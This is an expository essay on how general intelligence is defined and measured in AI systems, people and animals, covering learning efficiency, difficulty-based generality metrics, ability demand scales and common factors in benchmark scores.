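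Learning speed also depends on what an agent already knows. A violinist will learn the viola much faster than a beginner will, but that doesn't make the violinist a better learner. Gemini with its manuals is a similar case. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend this kind of head start. They want agents to acquire general knowledge from unlabelled data and build models of how the world works, so that each new task needs little practice. This is probably good engineering, but a measure of speed alone would give the highest score to the agent that had prepared the most. They mention "realistic resource constraints" but don't say whether earlier training counts towards them.

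The definition also reintroduces breadth, because an agent that can learn to beat humans at *any* task humans can do needs at least the breadth that they refuse to call general in people. They consider the goal feasible because the agent doesn't have to do everything at once. This is an advantage over definitions that require the agent to have every skill already. But the definition sets no time limit, so an agent that needed a thousand years for each task would still meet it, though with a low score.

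Besides the finite-energy argument, Goldfeder and colleagues cite the achievements of specialized AI systems. DeepMind's AlphaFold greatly improved predictions of protein structure because its designers chose the data and the architecture for that one problem. Goldfeder and colleagues expect competition to favour such systems, since buyers will neglect a model that is mediocre at the task they need done. They also see an opportunity for specialized systems where human judgement is unreliable, as in statistics with many variables. For broader jobs, they would have engineers design a system that connects several specialized ones.

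This is a good argument for specialised products, but SAI refers to the system that makes them. Chollet separates the learner from the programs it writes. A single learner could write one program that folds proteins and another that folds laundry. Each program could be as narrow as its job requires, but the learner would still have to be broad. AlphaFold can't learn to fold laundry, so it is not an SAI. Its engineers did the adapting, and they could have worked on something else. A person or system would also have to choose and connect the specialised programs, which is itself a broad task.

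### When performance is the better test

Chollet accepts that performance is the right measure when people only want the task done exactly as specified. A patient who needs an operation next week should ask how many of these operations the surgeon has done and how they turned out. How quickly the surgeon learned is irrelevant. Performance is also the right measure for a dangerous skill in a machine, because the skill can do just as much harm if the machine needed a lot of data to learn it.

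Reliability is another reason to look at performance. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes a test of 20 basic abilities, with 544 elementary questions about texts and images. The test checks whether a model answers correctly every time, including when the wording changes slightly. An agent that masters an unfamiliar game in a few moves could still fail this test, and for most office work that failure would matter more than how fast it learned the game.

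Efficiency can also undervalue agents that have finished learning. Legg and Hutter's question about whether a child is as intelligent as an adult comes up again with the learner Prepared, which scored worst in the table although it already knew nearly everything it needed. That low score is no reason to avoid Prepared if the tasks will never change, but it matters if an unexpected task arrives, because the formula provides no evidence that Prepared could learn it.

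As the scope of tasks grows, it becomes harder to produce skill through built-in knowledge or training data alone. A developer can store good responses for one video game, but not for every street. Chollet cites a finding that 30 million driving situations were not enough to teach a network to drive by imitation. If a car drives well for years in cities its developers never mapped or simulated, it must be generalising, and we don't need to see its training data to know that. Performance over a wide scope can therefore be good evidence of adaptability, as long as the developers could not foresee the tasks.

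Every test of learning is a series of performance tests, so an evaluator can report both performance and learning. The first score on an unfamiliar task shows what the agent can do immediately, and the scores after each hour of practice show how fast it learns. Agent R's scores would rise, while P's and Q's would stay flat. These scores can't show how much training the agent had before the first test, and for a commercial model usually only the developer knows that.

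## Can generality be measured separately from ability?

An agent can be general even if it fails at the hardest tasks. In *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, Fernando Martínez-Plumed and José Hernández-Orallo give the example of a pocket calculator, which people consider general at multiplication even though it can't multiply numbers too long for its display. People wouldn't call a calculator general if it could multiply only even numbers. The ordinary calculator fails only at problems harder than those it can do, while the even-number calculator can work out 4 × 6 but not 3 × 5, which is no harder.

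Evenness alone can mislead because it ignores difficulty. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) describes two agents that both average 0.625 on six tasks. The even agent has similar scores on all six, with a variance of 0.016, while the uneven agent fails two tasks completely and has a variance of 0.203. The even agent looks more general, but not once the questions are sorted by difficulty. The uneven agent does well on the easy questions and fails the hard ones, whereas the even agent always gets one kind of question wrong, however easy it is. Q, which scored 55 on all four tasks in the first section, might have the same weakness as the even agent.

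### Success plotted against difficulty

An *agent characteristic curve* shows an agent's success rate at each level of difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and his co-authors summarise the curve with two numbers. *Capability* is the area under it, which is roughly how far up the difficulty scale the agent gets. *Generality* is higher the less an agent's results vary among tasks of equal difficulty. The 2018 formula for generality is

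$$\gamma = \frac{1}{\sum_h \sigma_h^2},$$

where $\sigma_h^2$ is the variance of the agent's scores on tasks of difficulty $h$. A level adds nothing to the sum if the agent solves all of its tasks or none of them.

Suppose a test has five levels of difficulty, with two tasks at each. Agent A solves both tasks at levels 1 and 2 and none above. Agent B solves one of the two tasks at each of levels 1 to 4 and neither at level 5. Both agents solve four tasks, and if each level is one unit wide, both have an area of 2. A's results never vary within a level, so its variances add up to 0 and its generality is infinite. B's results have a variance of 0.25 at each of four levels, so its variances add up to 1 and its generality is 1.

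The 2021 formula uses the shape of the whole curve. If $\psi(h)$ is the success rate at difficulty $h$, then capability $\Psi$, spread $S$ and generality $\Gamma$ are

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh, \qquad S = \sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh - \Psi^2}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{S}.$$

The integral inside the square root grows as the agent's successes move up the scale. For a given capability, it is smallest when the agent solves everything up to one point on the scale and nothing beyond it, which makes the spread zero. A's spread is $\sqrt{2 \times 2 - 2^2} = 0$, so its generality is again infinite. B's spread is $\sqrt{2 \times 4 - 2^2} = 2$, so its generality is 0.5. The table adds three more agents.

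| Agent | Tasks solved | Capability | Generality (2018) | Generality (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both at levels 1 and 2 | 2 | infinite | infinite |
| B | One of the two at levels 1 to 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | Both at levels 4 and 5 | 2 | infinite | 0.29 |
| D | Both at level 1 | 1 | infinite | infinite |
| E | All ten | 5 | infinite | infinite |

The two formulas differ most on C, which solves the hardest tasks and fails all the easier ones. The 2018 formula measures only consistency within each level, so it gives C the maximum generality. The 2021 formula gives C the lowest generality possible for its capability on this test. The 2021 result seems right, since Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo themselves wrote that such an agent would be "a strange specimen".

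The 2018 formula also fails if each level has only one task, because a single result can't vary and every agent would be maximally general. The 2021 formula avoids this problem, but it needs a difficulty scale on which the distances between levels are meaningful. Stretching the scale would change B's spread even though B still solved the same tasks.

### Perfectly general and nearly useless

Agent D solves only the two easiest tasks, yet it is as general as E, which solves all ten. An agent that solves nothing, such as a stone, also has no spread and is therefore maximally general. This makes generality alone unsuitable for grading intelligence. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues intend it to accompany capability and to allow for weak but general agents, such as an assistant that can do only simple things, but a wide range of them.

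Generality makes a capable agent's performance more predictable. If a maximally general agent can solve a task, it can also solve every easier one. An employer who sees A solve a task at level 2 can trust it with anything at level 1. Seeing B solve a task at level 4 doesn't give the same assurance, because B fails half of the easiest tasks.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also use the measure to suggest why general intelligence might evolve. Easy problems take fewer resources, so an animal with a small brain does better by coping with two easy situations than with one hard one. This assumes the situations are equally common and rewarding. An animal that gets most of its food through one difficult skill has good reason to specialise.

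Neither formula measures breadth. A chess program that solves every chess problem up to some difficulty, and none beyond it, is maximally general on a test that contains only chess. Its generality drops once the evaluator adds easy translations, which the program can't do. The evaluator still has to choose the scope and decide how hard a translation is compared with a chess problem.

To compare tests with different difficulty scales, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues convert generality to a number between −1 and 1. An agent that solves only the hardest tasks gets −1, one whose success rate is the same at every level gets 0, and one whose success drops straight from 100% to zero gets 1. If the test runs up to difficulty $q$, the conversion amounts to

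$$\gamma_{\text{norm}} = 1 - \frac{S^2}{\Psi\,(q-\Psi)}.$$

(Their printed formula also takes a square root, but for any agent with a positive score this would be the root of a negative number.)

On the five-level test, A scores 1, B scores 0.33 and C scores −1. But these scores depend on the hardest level included. If the evaluator adds five harder levels and all three agents fail them, B rises to 0.75 and C to 0.25, although their answers to the original ten tasks are the same. A difference between scores on two tests may therefore reflect the tests' ranges of difficulty more than the agents.

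### People, rats and programs

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied their measures to existing and new results from people, other animals and machines. The table shows most of them. In the last column, a positive number means that more capable agents tended to be more general.

| Test | Agents | Mean generality (−1 to 1) | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
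| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Recognising distorted images | People, macaques, six neural networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Remembering smells | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Identifying irises (difficulty from similar flowers) | 419 programs | 0.75 | −0.32 |
| Identifying irises (difficulty from a decision tree) | 419 programs | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Chess tournament | 12 programs | 0.73 | 0.09 |
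| Physical reasoning | 53 orangutans | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Primate test battery | People, chimpanzees, orangutans | 0.91 | 0.14 |

Most of the correlations are close to zero, so the more capable agents were usually neither broader nor narrower in this sense. The 0.92 for image recognition is an exception, but it comes from only eight groups and a small range of difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suspect that the experiment's design produced it. People had both the highest capability and the highest generality on that test. Unlike any of the networks, people and macaques always had an accuracy above 60% on the least distorted images.

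The letter series show most clearly what the measure can detect. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet did very well overall, but they were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series that fitted their method and missed easier ones that followed a different rule, a pattern that an average score would have hidden.

In a set of simple environments where agents learned from rewards, Q-learning programs had about the same capability as people but higher generality. Individual people also vary a great deal. In the maze test, where they had to find a route that collected as many dots as possible, about 13% did worse on the easier mazes than on the harder ones.

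The 2018 paper shows why it helps to separate generality from evenness. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo collected results for about 40 learning methods on old Atari games and for 23 programs in a video game competition. The stronger programs had much less even scores, and the correlations between ability and evenness were −0.68 and −0.84. But the correlations between ability and generality, which they estimated from the steepness of each curve, were only −0.16 and −0.03. The strong programs' scores were uneven mostly because some games were harder than others. Judged by evenness alone, the field would have seemed to be progressing by building specialists.

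### Generality instead of intelligence

In November 2025, Ruchira Dhar, Ninell Oldenburg and Anders Søgaard argued in *On the Measure of a Model* that evaluators should measure generality and drop the idea of intelligence. They think intelligence tests for AI rely on three assumptions: that a system should handle many tasks, that a fixed set of tasks can represent the ones that matter, and that a real trait called intelligence explains the test results. They keep only the assumption about many tasks.

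They are right that an evaluator can measure breadth without believing in a single underlying trait, just as we can count the languages someone speaks without a theory of linguistic talent. They also find that models rank differently on ARC-AGI puzzles than in rankings based on people's preferences between answers. This is a good reason to test the tasks one cares about, but it doesn't show that intelligence doesn't exist.

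Their thought experiment is less convincing. Three engineers build robots for handball, badminton and polo. The first aims for a high average and succeeds, the second assumes a fixed list of sports and neglects polo, and the third looks for "athletic intelligence" and fails because the sports make conflicting demands. But the first engineer faces the same demands, and the story stipulates that this engineer overcomes them without explaining how.

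Dhar and colleagues also define generality in two incompatible ways. They first define it as average performance. They then argue that an average is not enough, because it can give the same score to an agent that fails only trivial tasks and one that fails only the hardest. This is a sound objection, but it applies to their own first definition. Their second definition is the inverse of spread, which they attribute to the 2021 paper, but their formula for spread is different:

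$$S^2 = \int_0^\infty (h - \bar{h})^2\,\psi(h)\,dh.$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average difficulty of the agent's successes. The formula measures how widely the successes are spread along the difficulty scale, regardless of whether they are at the easy or hard end. On the five-level test, it gives A and C the same generality, 1.22, although A solves the easiest tasks and C the hardest. D, which solves only level 1, gets 3.46. E solves everything and gets 0.31, even lower than B's 0.61. By this definition, an agent that can do all the easy tasks becomes less general when it learns to do harder ones.

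Their main theorem is about how accurately a test estimates an agent's average. They claim that testing $n$ tasks with $m$ questions each reduces the error by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$ compared with testing one task with $m$ questions. The proof first derives an upper bound on the error of roughly $1/\sqrt{m} + 1/\sqrt{n}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. It then replaces this with $1/\sqrt{mn}$, which doesn't follow. With 100 tasks and 100 questions each, the first expression is 0.2 and the second is 0.01.

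If an evaluator happened to pick chess and translation and asked agent P a million questions about each, they would conclude with great confidence that P's average was 100. P's average over all four tasks is 55. More questions about chess or translation wouldn't correct the estimate, because they wouldn't reveal that P can't cook.

Even a correct proof would show only that testing more tasks gives a better estimate of the average. Someone who believes in a trait of general intelligence has the same reason to test more tasks, so the proof wouldn't support the conclusion that evaluation needs generality and not intelligence.

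### Who decides what is hard

A more serious weakness of the generality measures is that they take the order of difficulty as given. We could give any agent the maximum generality score by ranking the tasks it solves as easier than the ones it fails. If we moved B's four solved tasks to levels 1 and 2, B would get the same score as A. The order of difficulty therefore has to come from something other than the agent's own results.

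Difficulty ratings often come from the results of other agents. The 2018 paper rated an Atari game as hard if few programs reached human level at it. Such ratings can be strange. The paper rated *Tennis* hardest, but weaker programs were slightly more likely to reach human level at it than stronger ones, possibly because a program can avoid losing points by never serving. The method also couldn't rate eight games, because either every program reached human level or none did.

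Ratings of this kind also change with the population. Suppose eight out of ten programs solve task X and three solve task Y, so Y is harder. If someone adds ten copies of a new program that solves only Y, the success rates become 40% for X and 65% for Y, which makes X harder. Copying a program is easy, so this is a much bigger problem for machines than for people.

Using human difficulty instead gives a more stable population, but the order of difficulty may be very different for machines, as Moravec's paradox suggests. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers takes about 400 single-digit multiplications, which is trivial for a computer and very hard for a person without paper. Recognising a cup is effortless for a person but can take a neural network billions of arithmetic steps. On a scale of human difficulty, a calculator is like agent C, because it does something hard and fails at almost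 everything easy. People have the same profile if difficulty is measured in computing steps, since they can see but fail at easy multiplications.

The choice of difficulty scale affects the dispute over whether humans are general. A scale based on what humans find difficult will tend to make people look general, and Goldfeder and colleagues made a similar complaint about human lists of tasks. People could look specialised, as LeCun says they are, if difficulty were measured in computing steps instead.

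A third option is to calculate difficulty from the task itself. This worked fairly well for the letter series, which Hernández-Orallo and colleagues rated in the same way as those in the C-test. The rating used no human results, yet people did better on the series rated easy, and their mean generality was 0.45. But few everyday tasks can be described so neatly, and nobody knows how to calculate the difficulty of a task like comforting a friend.

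The results can also depend on how difficulty is measured. In the iris test, a program identifies the species of a flower from four measurements. One measure rates a flower as difficult if the most similar flowers belong to other species, and another if a decision tree needs many questions to classify it. Switching between them changed the correlation between capability and generality from −0.32 to 0.11. The most capable of the 419 programs was a neural network under one measure and a simpler statistical method under the other, and the most general program also changed.

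A low generality score is therefore ambiguous. In the smell test, rats had to tell a new smell from one they had met before, and the difficulty rating was the number of smells to remember, up to about 70. Their success hardly depended on that number. This might mean that rats are inconsistent, or that the number of smells doesn't determine how hard the task is for them. The score doesn't show which explanation is right, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues accept that it partly measures how well the difficulty scale explains the behaviour.

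### Eighteen scales instead of one

A single scale also hides why a task is hard. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead rates each question on 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's beliefs, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how long it takes to complete. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5+". A separate rating records how hard it is to guess the answer.

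Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. Zhou and colleagues would predict that the model will fail, and could attribute the failure to the second scale, where the question demands 4 and the model reaches only 2. They wouldn't need to know how any other model did.

They had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks on all 18 scales, using written descriptions and examples of each level. Five members of the team checked a sample of 50 questions per scale. Their agreed ratings matched GPT-4o's well, with an average agreement of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. The team then tested 15 language models and drew a characteristic curve for each model on each scale. At each level, a curve includes only questions that demand no more than that level on the other scales. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it would succeed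 half the time.

Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If a tester added 500 copies of the hardest questions, the model's average would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. Unlike any average over tasks, this measure of ability doesn't depend on the mix of questions, at least when the added questions are copies of old ones.

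The profiles also show that models improve in different ways. Larger models mainly gained knowledge, while models trained to reason step by step improved in logic, mathematics, picking out relevant information, and social understanding. The result for social understanding is tentative because it rests on only about 300 questions.

The strongest evidence for the scales is that they help predict which new questions a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple predictor for each model on the ratings alone. They compared it with a predictor based on the words in each question and with a language model trained on the full text. The scores below are the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

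| New questions from | Demand ratings | Words in the question | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The demand ratings have no real advantage on familiar tasks, but they predict best on new benchmarks, where the predictor based on words does no better than guessing. Once the questions have ratings, training the predictor takes four seconds for each model, compared with 300 hours for the language model. A predictor that scores 0.75 still makes many mistakes, and the score for predicting the results of OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, was only 0.71. Some of the success comes from the ratings for length, unusualness and guessability, which are not abilities.

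Other researchers have begun to use the scales. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of them to choose smaller sets of test questions. *Nature* published the original study in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*.

The scales are least reliable at the top. o1 already answered 84% of the questions correctly, and few questions reached level 5, so there was little evidence of where the best models fail. To fit the curves, Zhou and colleagues added an artificial point at level 20, where they assumed certain failure, and gave it half the total weight. Ability scores above 5 therefore depend partly on this assumption. The researchers propose a second set of descriptions for levels 5 to 10, which newer models will need. The current scales also cover only text, so they can't measure the physical skills at issue in Moravec's paradox.

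Zhou and colleagues' measures don't depend on which other models take the test, but their levels refer to people, even though Zhou and colleagues call the measures independent of any population. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 100 could answer a level 3 question, and about one in 10,000 could answer a level 5 question. This is supposed to make the scales comparable, so that a level 4 question in logic is as demanding as a level 4 question in chemistry. But a different population could find one of them much harder than the other.

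The predictions suggest that human difficulty is a reasonable guide to what is difficult for language models. That may be because these models learned from human writing. If so, the scales might work much less well for a robot or a system trained entirely on simulated games. Even for language models, the guide is imperfect. Zhou and colleagues note that current systems can solve very hard university mathematics yet fail at some basic arithmetic.

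Whether a human scale is a weakness depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Someone who uses a model at work will assume that it can do things that seem easier than what it has just done. Measuring generality on a human scale shows how safe that assumption is, even if the order of difficulty would be different for another kind of mind. But someone who wants to know whether people are more general than machines can't use a scale based on human difficulty.

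## Does a common factor in test scores show that intelligence is general?

Psychologists call intelligence general because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported this pattern in children, whose performance in one school subject correlated with their performance in others and with how accurately they could tell musical notes apart. He attributed it to a single general ability, *g*. Later researchers found the same pattern, called the *positive manifold*, in nearly every set of mental tests they gave to a large group of people. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between two such tests at 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

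### One factor from three tests

Suppose a large group of people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and mental rotation. Vocabulary correlates 0.56 with arithmetic and 0.40 with rotation, and arithmetic correlates 0.35 with rotation. In Spearman's model, each score has one part that comes from the common factor and another that is specific to the test. A test's *loading*, $\lambda$, is its correlation with the factor. If the specific parts are unrelated to each other, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so

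$$\lambda_{\text{vocabulary}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.56 \times 0.40}{0.35}} = 0.8.$$

The same method gives loadings of 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.5 for rotation. *Variance* measures how much a test's scores differ, and the square of the test's loading is the share of that variance the factor accounts for. The squares here are 0.64, 0.49 and 0.25, so the factor accounts for an average of 46% of the variance across the three tests.

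Three tests can't show whether a one-factor model is right, because three loadings can be chosen to fit three correlations. A fourth test adds three correlations but only one loading, so the model can fail to fit. In practice, similar tests usually correlate more strongly than a single factor predicts, which is why the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model has broad abilities as well as *g*. In *The evolution of general intelligence*, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) say that *g* typically accounts for about 40% of the variance in people's scores.

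### Three explanations of the same pattern

Spearman attributed the common factor to one underlying ability that contributes to every test. Researchers who agree have suggested that this ability might be mental energy, the speed of the nervous system or a particular brain network.

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that tests could correlate even if no single ability contributed to all of them. In his model, each test draws on many small components of the mind, and different tests use overlapping sets of them. Suppose there are only three components, A, B and C, which vary independently from person to person. Vocabulary uses A and B, arithmetic uses B and C, and rotation uses A and C. If the components contribute equally, any two tests share one of their two components and correlate 0.5. A single common factor then accounts for 50% of the variance in scores, although no component contributes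 to all three tests.

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation, *mutualism*, in 2006. They adapted a model from ecology in which species help each other grow, as *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes. In their version, abilities start out independent and help each other during development. For example, language helps a child think, and thinking helps the child learn language. The growth of ability $i$ is

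$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + \frac{a_i x_i}{K_i}\sum_{j \ne i} M_{ij}x_j.$$

Here $x_i$ is the current level of ability $i$, $a_i$ is its growth rate, $K_i$ is the limit it would reach alone, and $M_{ij}$ is how much ability $j$ helps it grow. Growth stops when $x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \ne i} M_{ij}x_j$. The table shows four people with two abilities, with $M_{12} = M_{21} = 0.5$.

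| Person | Vocabulary limit | Reasoning limit | Final vocabulary | Final reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 26.7 | 33.3 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 33.3 | 26.7 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 |

The limits are uncorrelated, but the final abilities correlate 0.8.

Some evidence supports mutualism. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* (Kievit et al., 2017) reports on 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom were tested twice, about a year and a half apart. People with larger vocabularies improved more at reasoning puzzles, and better reasoners gained more vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than a model with a single general factor did. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) reports the same result in 227 children aged 6 to 8. But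 both studies were observational, so something else, such as schooling, could have contributed to both abilities. They also cover only two of the many abilities that correlate.

The three explanations are hard to tell apart using test scores alone. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that factors from entirely different sets of tests correlate above 0.95. A single underlying ability would explain this, but so would Thomson's model, if each set is varied enough to use most of the mind's components. Krakauer therefore distinguishes *psychometric g*, the well-established statistical pattern, from *psychological g*, a single capacity that would cause the pattern but is not well established.

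### Five calculators

Even psychological *g* would not show that anyone's intelligence is general. Five pocket calculators that differ only in speed illustrate why. The table lists how many problems each can solve in a minute, and how many French sentences it can translate.

| Calculator | Additions | Multiplications | Divisions | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 40 | 0 |
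| 3 | 300 | 150 | 60 | 0 |
| 4 | 400 | 200 | 80 | 0 |
| 5 | 500 | 250 | 100 | 0 |

The calculators can do only arithmetic, yet a single factor accounts for 100% of the variance in their scores, more than twice the usual figure for people. They rank in the same order on all three arithmetic tests, and every correlation between those tests is 1. The factor has a single real cause, speed.

The translation test doesn't weaken the factor. All five calculators score zero on it, so there are no differences for the factor to explain, and a statistician would have to leave the test out. Factor analysis therefore can't detect a weakness that every member of the population has.

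As Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out, the *g* factor is a feature of a population and doesn't measure the generality of an agent. If five identical agents each score 90 on chess, translation, bookkeeping and cooking, they are all broadly able, but their scores don't differ, so there are no correlations and no common factor. Doubling every agent's score on every test would also leave the correlations in a population unchanged.

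*g* can't settle the dispute over whether humans are too specialised to be called general, because a test that everyone fails would not affect it. A test of finding moths by echo would be close to that, since hardly anyone can do it. LeCun could accept everything psychologists have found about *g* and still say that human intelligence is narrow.

The factor is still useful for comparing people. Burkart and colleagues note that it predicts success at school and work better than specific abilities do. It also allows rough predictions from one test to another. If two tests have a correlation of 0.45, someone who is well above average on one will probably be above average on the other, though by less than half as much. This predicts how someone compares with other people, not how many kinds of task they can do.

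Ilić and Gignac discuss Gignac and Szodorai's proposal to define artificial general intelligence by the positive manifold instead of by a human level of ability. That definition alone would include the five calculators. Gignac and Szodorai avoid this by also expecting the pattern to hold across verbal and spatial tests. But then the variety of the tests excludes the calculators, and someone has to choose that variety, as with any other scope.

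### Mice, apes and modules

Finding a common factor in other animals would show that it doesn't depend on language or schooling. Burkart and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2017. The best of it comes from mice tested on tasks such as learning to avoid danger, telling smells apart and finding their way through a maze. The table shows some of the positive results.

| Animals | Sample | Variance the factor accounts for |
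|---|---|---|
| Mice | 241 | 38% |
| Rhesus macaques | 30 | 48% |
| Border collies | 68 | 17% |
| New Zealand robins | 16 | 34% |
| Primates, compared by species | 62 species | 65% |

The last row is about a different question, whether species that do well at one thing, such as using tools, also do well at others, such as learning from each other. A more varied sample usually gives a higher percentage, and primate species differ from one another far more than individual macaques do, so the 65% doesn't show that the factor is stronger across species.

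Results for great apes conflict. One study of 99 chimpanzees found a common factor that was partly heritable, and the pattern persisted when researchers retested 86 of them two years later. Another study, of 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children, found no single factor in either group. Psychologists regularly find *g* in people, so its absence in the children suggests that the tests or the statistical method may be at fault. Burkart and colleagues point out that the tests included social tasks, which human intelligence tests usually leave out.

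They also argue that negative results from small samples are unreliable, because a study with few animals can easily miss a real factor. This is true, but their hypothesis is hard to refute if they count positive results as evidence and dismiss negative ones because the samples were too small.

The main alternative is a mind made of *modules*, separate mechanisms that each evolved to solve one problem. Some birds that store food have an excellent memory for places without being unusually clever in other ways. A digging wasp that measures a hole for its larva has to start over if interrupted. Supporters of this view argue that evolution can add modules one at a time, and that modules work quickly without much learning. *A Modular Mind?* tested the idea on individual animals from seven primate species. According to Burkart and colleagues, the results did not fit a general factor, and differences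 between species and kinds of task explained most of the variance.

Burkart and colleagues think animal and human minds combine modules with general abilities. They distinguish *primary* modules, which evolved, from *secondary* ones, which an individual acquires through practice. Someone who has solved hundreds of equations can solve them quickly and effortlessly, even though humans didn't evolve a module for algebra. The speed of a skill therefore doesn't show that it is innate. They suggest looking at how much a skill varies between individuals with similar genes, since learned skills should vary more.

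Several commentaries on the article objected to its use of *g*. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction and that patterns in test scores don't reveal what kind of mental processes produced them. Arden and Zietsch (2017) made a similar objection in their title, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. Arden had co-written the study that found a common factor in border collies.

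The commentators are right about the statistics, because a mind made only of modules could produce a strong common factor if poor nutrition or disease weakened all of an animal's modules together. The factor would then reflect health rather than a general way of solving problems. A later study of dogs, *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, treats its common factor more cautiously, as a statistical construct until other evidence supports it.

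Experiments that change one ability are better evidence than correlations. Burkart and colleagues describe one in which researchers trained 29 mice on working-memory tasks. The training improved the mice's general factor, mostly by improving their attention, which suggests that attention contributes to many kinds of learning in mice. But a shared mechanism is different from breadth, as the calculators' speed shows, and none of these mice learned anything a mouse normally can't.

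### Common factors among AI models

Researchers can do the same analysis on AI models, using benchmarks instead of mental tests. Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 language models from a public website and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The models' scores on 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac had expected separate factors for reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics, but found only one smaller factor, which combined knowledge and reading. None of the tests was spatial, and many drew their questions from the same collection, so some of the correlation may come from the similarity of the tests.

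Two later studies also found a single strong factor. In *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025), the factor did not explain some correlations, such as one between two tests that both include mathematics. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed ten benchmarks and 156 models, and interpreted its strong factor as a weakness of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

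Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model gets a higher score if it does better on harder benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied *principal component analysis* to the data behind an earlier version of the index. The first component is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it.

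| Source | Models | Benchmarks | Method | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 90% |
| Krakauer, after removing the trend over time | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 77% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least eight scores | Those from 2023 or later | Principal components | About 50% |

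The percentages aren't directly comparable, because principal component analysis also counts variance specific to each test and so gives higher figures. It would give 63% for the three human tests at the start of this section, where factor analysis gave 46%. Even with five unrelated benchmarks, the first component would account for at least 20% of the variance. Epoch AI also estimated missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the common pattern look stronger.

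Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors instead of one, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts between studies to the choice of models and tests, which in AI research rarely covers all the relevant abilities. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which uses data on more than 4,000 models, also warns that leaderboard scores contain a lot of noise. Random noise would hide part of a common factor. An error shared across benchmarks could create one, because a model that puts its answers in an unexpected format, for example, might lose marks on every benchmark.

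### Why models improve together

The simplest explanation for a strong common factor is that the sample covers several years and newer models generally beat older ones at everything. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children of different ages. Krakauer found that release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in each of his five benchmarks. Removing this trend reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%, so time explains only part of the common factor.

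Krakauer also compared seven models from 2023 and early 2024 with seven from mid-2024. The first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77%, and he concludes that models have become more specialised. His conclusion seems too confident with so few models. The average score also rose from 59% to 80%, and scores close to full marks have less room to differ, which can weaken correlations. Even a weaker common factor would not mean that the newer models were less broad.

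His evidence for trade-offs between skills is weaker still. After he subtracts the first component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks become negative, with an average of −0.24. He infers that models gain some skills at the expense of others. But the five benchmarks have almost equal weights in that component, so each model's five remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. For five equally variable scores that add up to zero, the average correlation is about −0.25 whatever the models are like. Of the other three correlations, one is practically zero. The two clearly positive ones, between competition mathematics and advanced science and between school arithmetic and programming, may be more informative.

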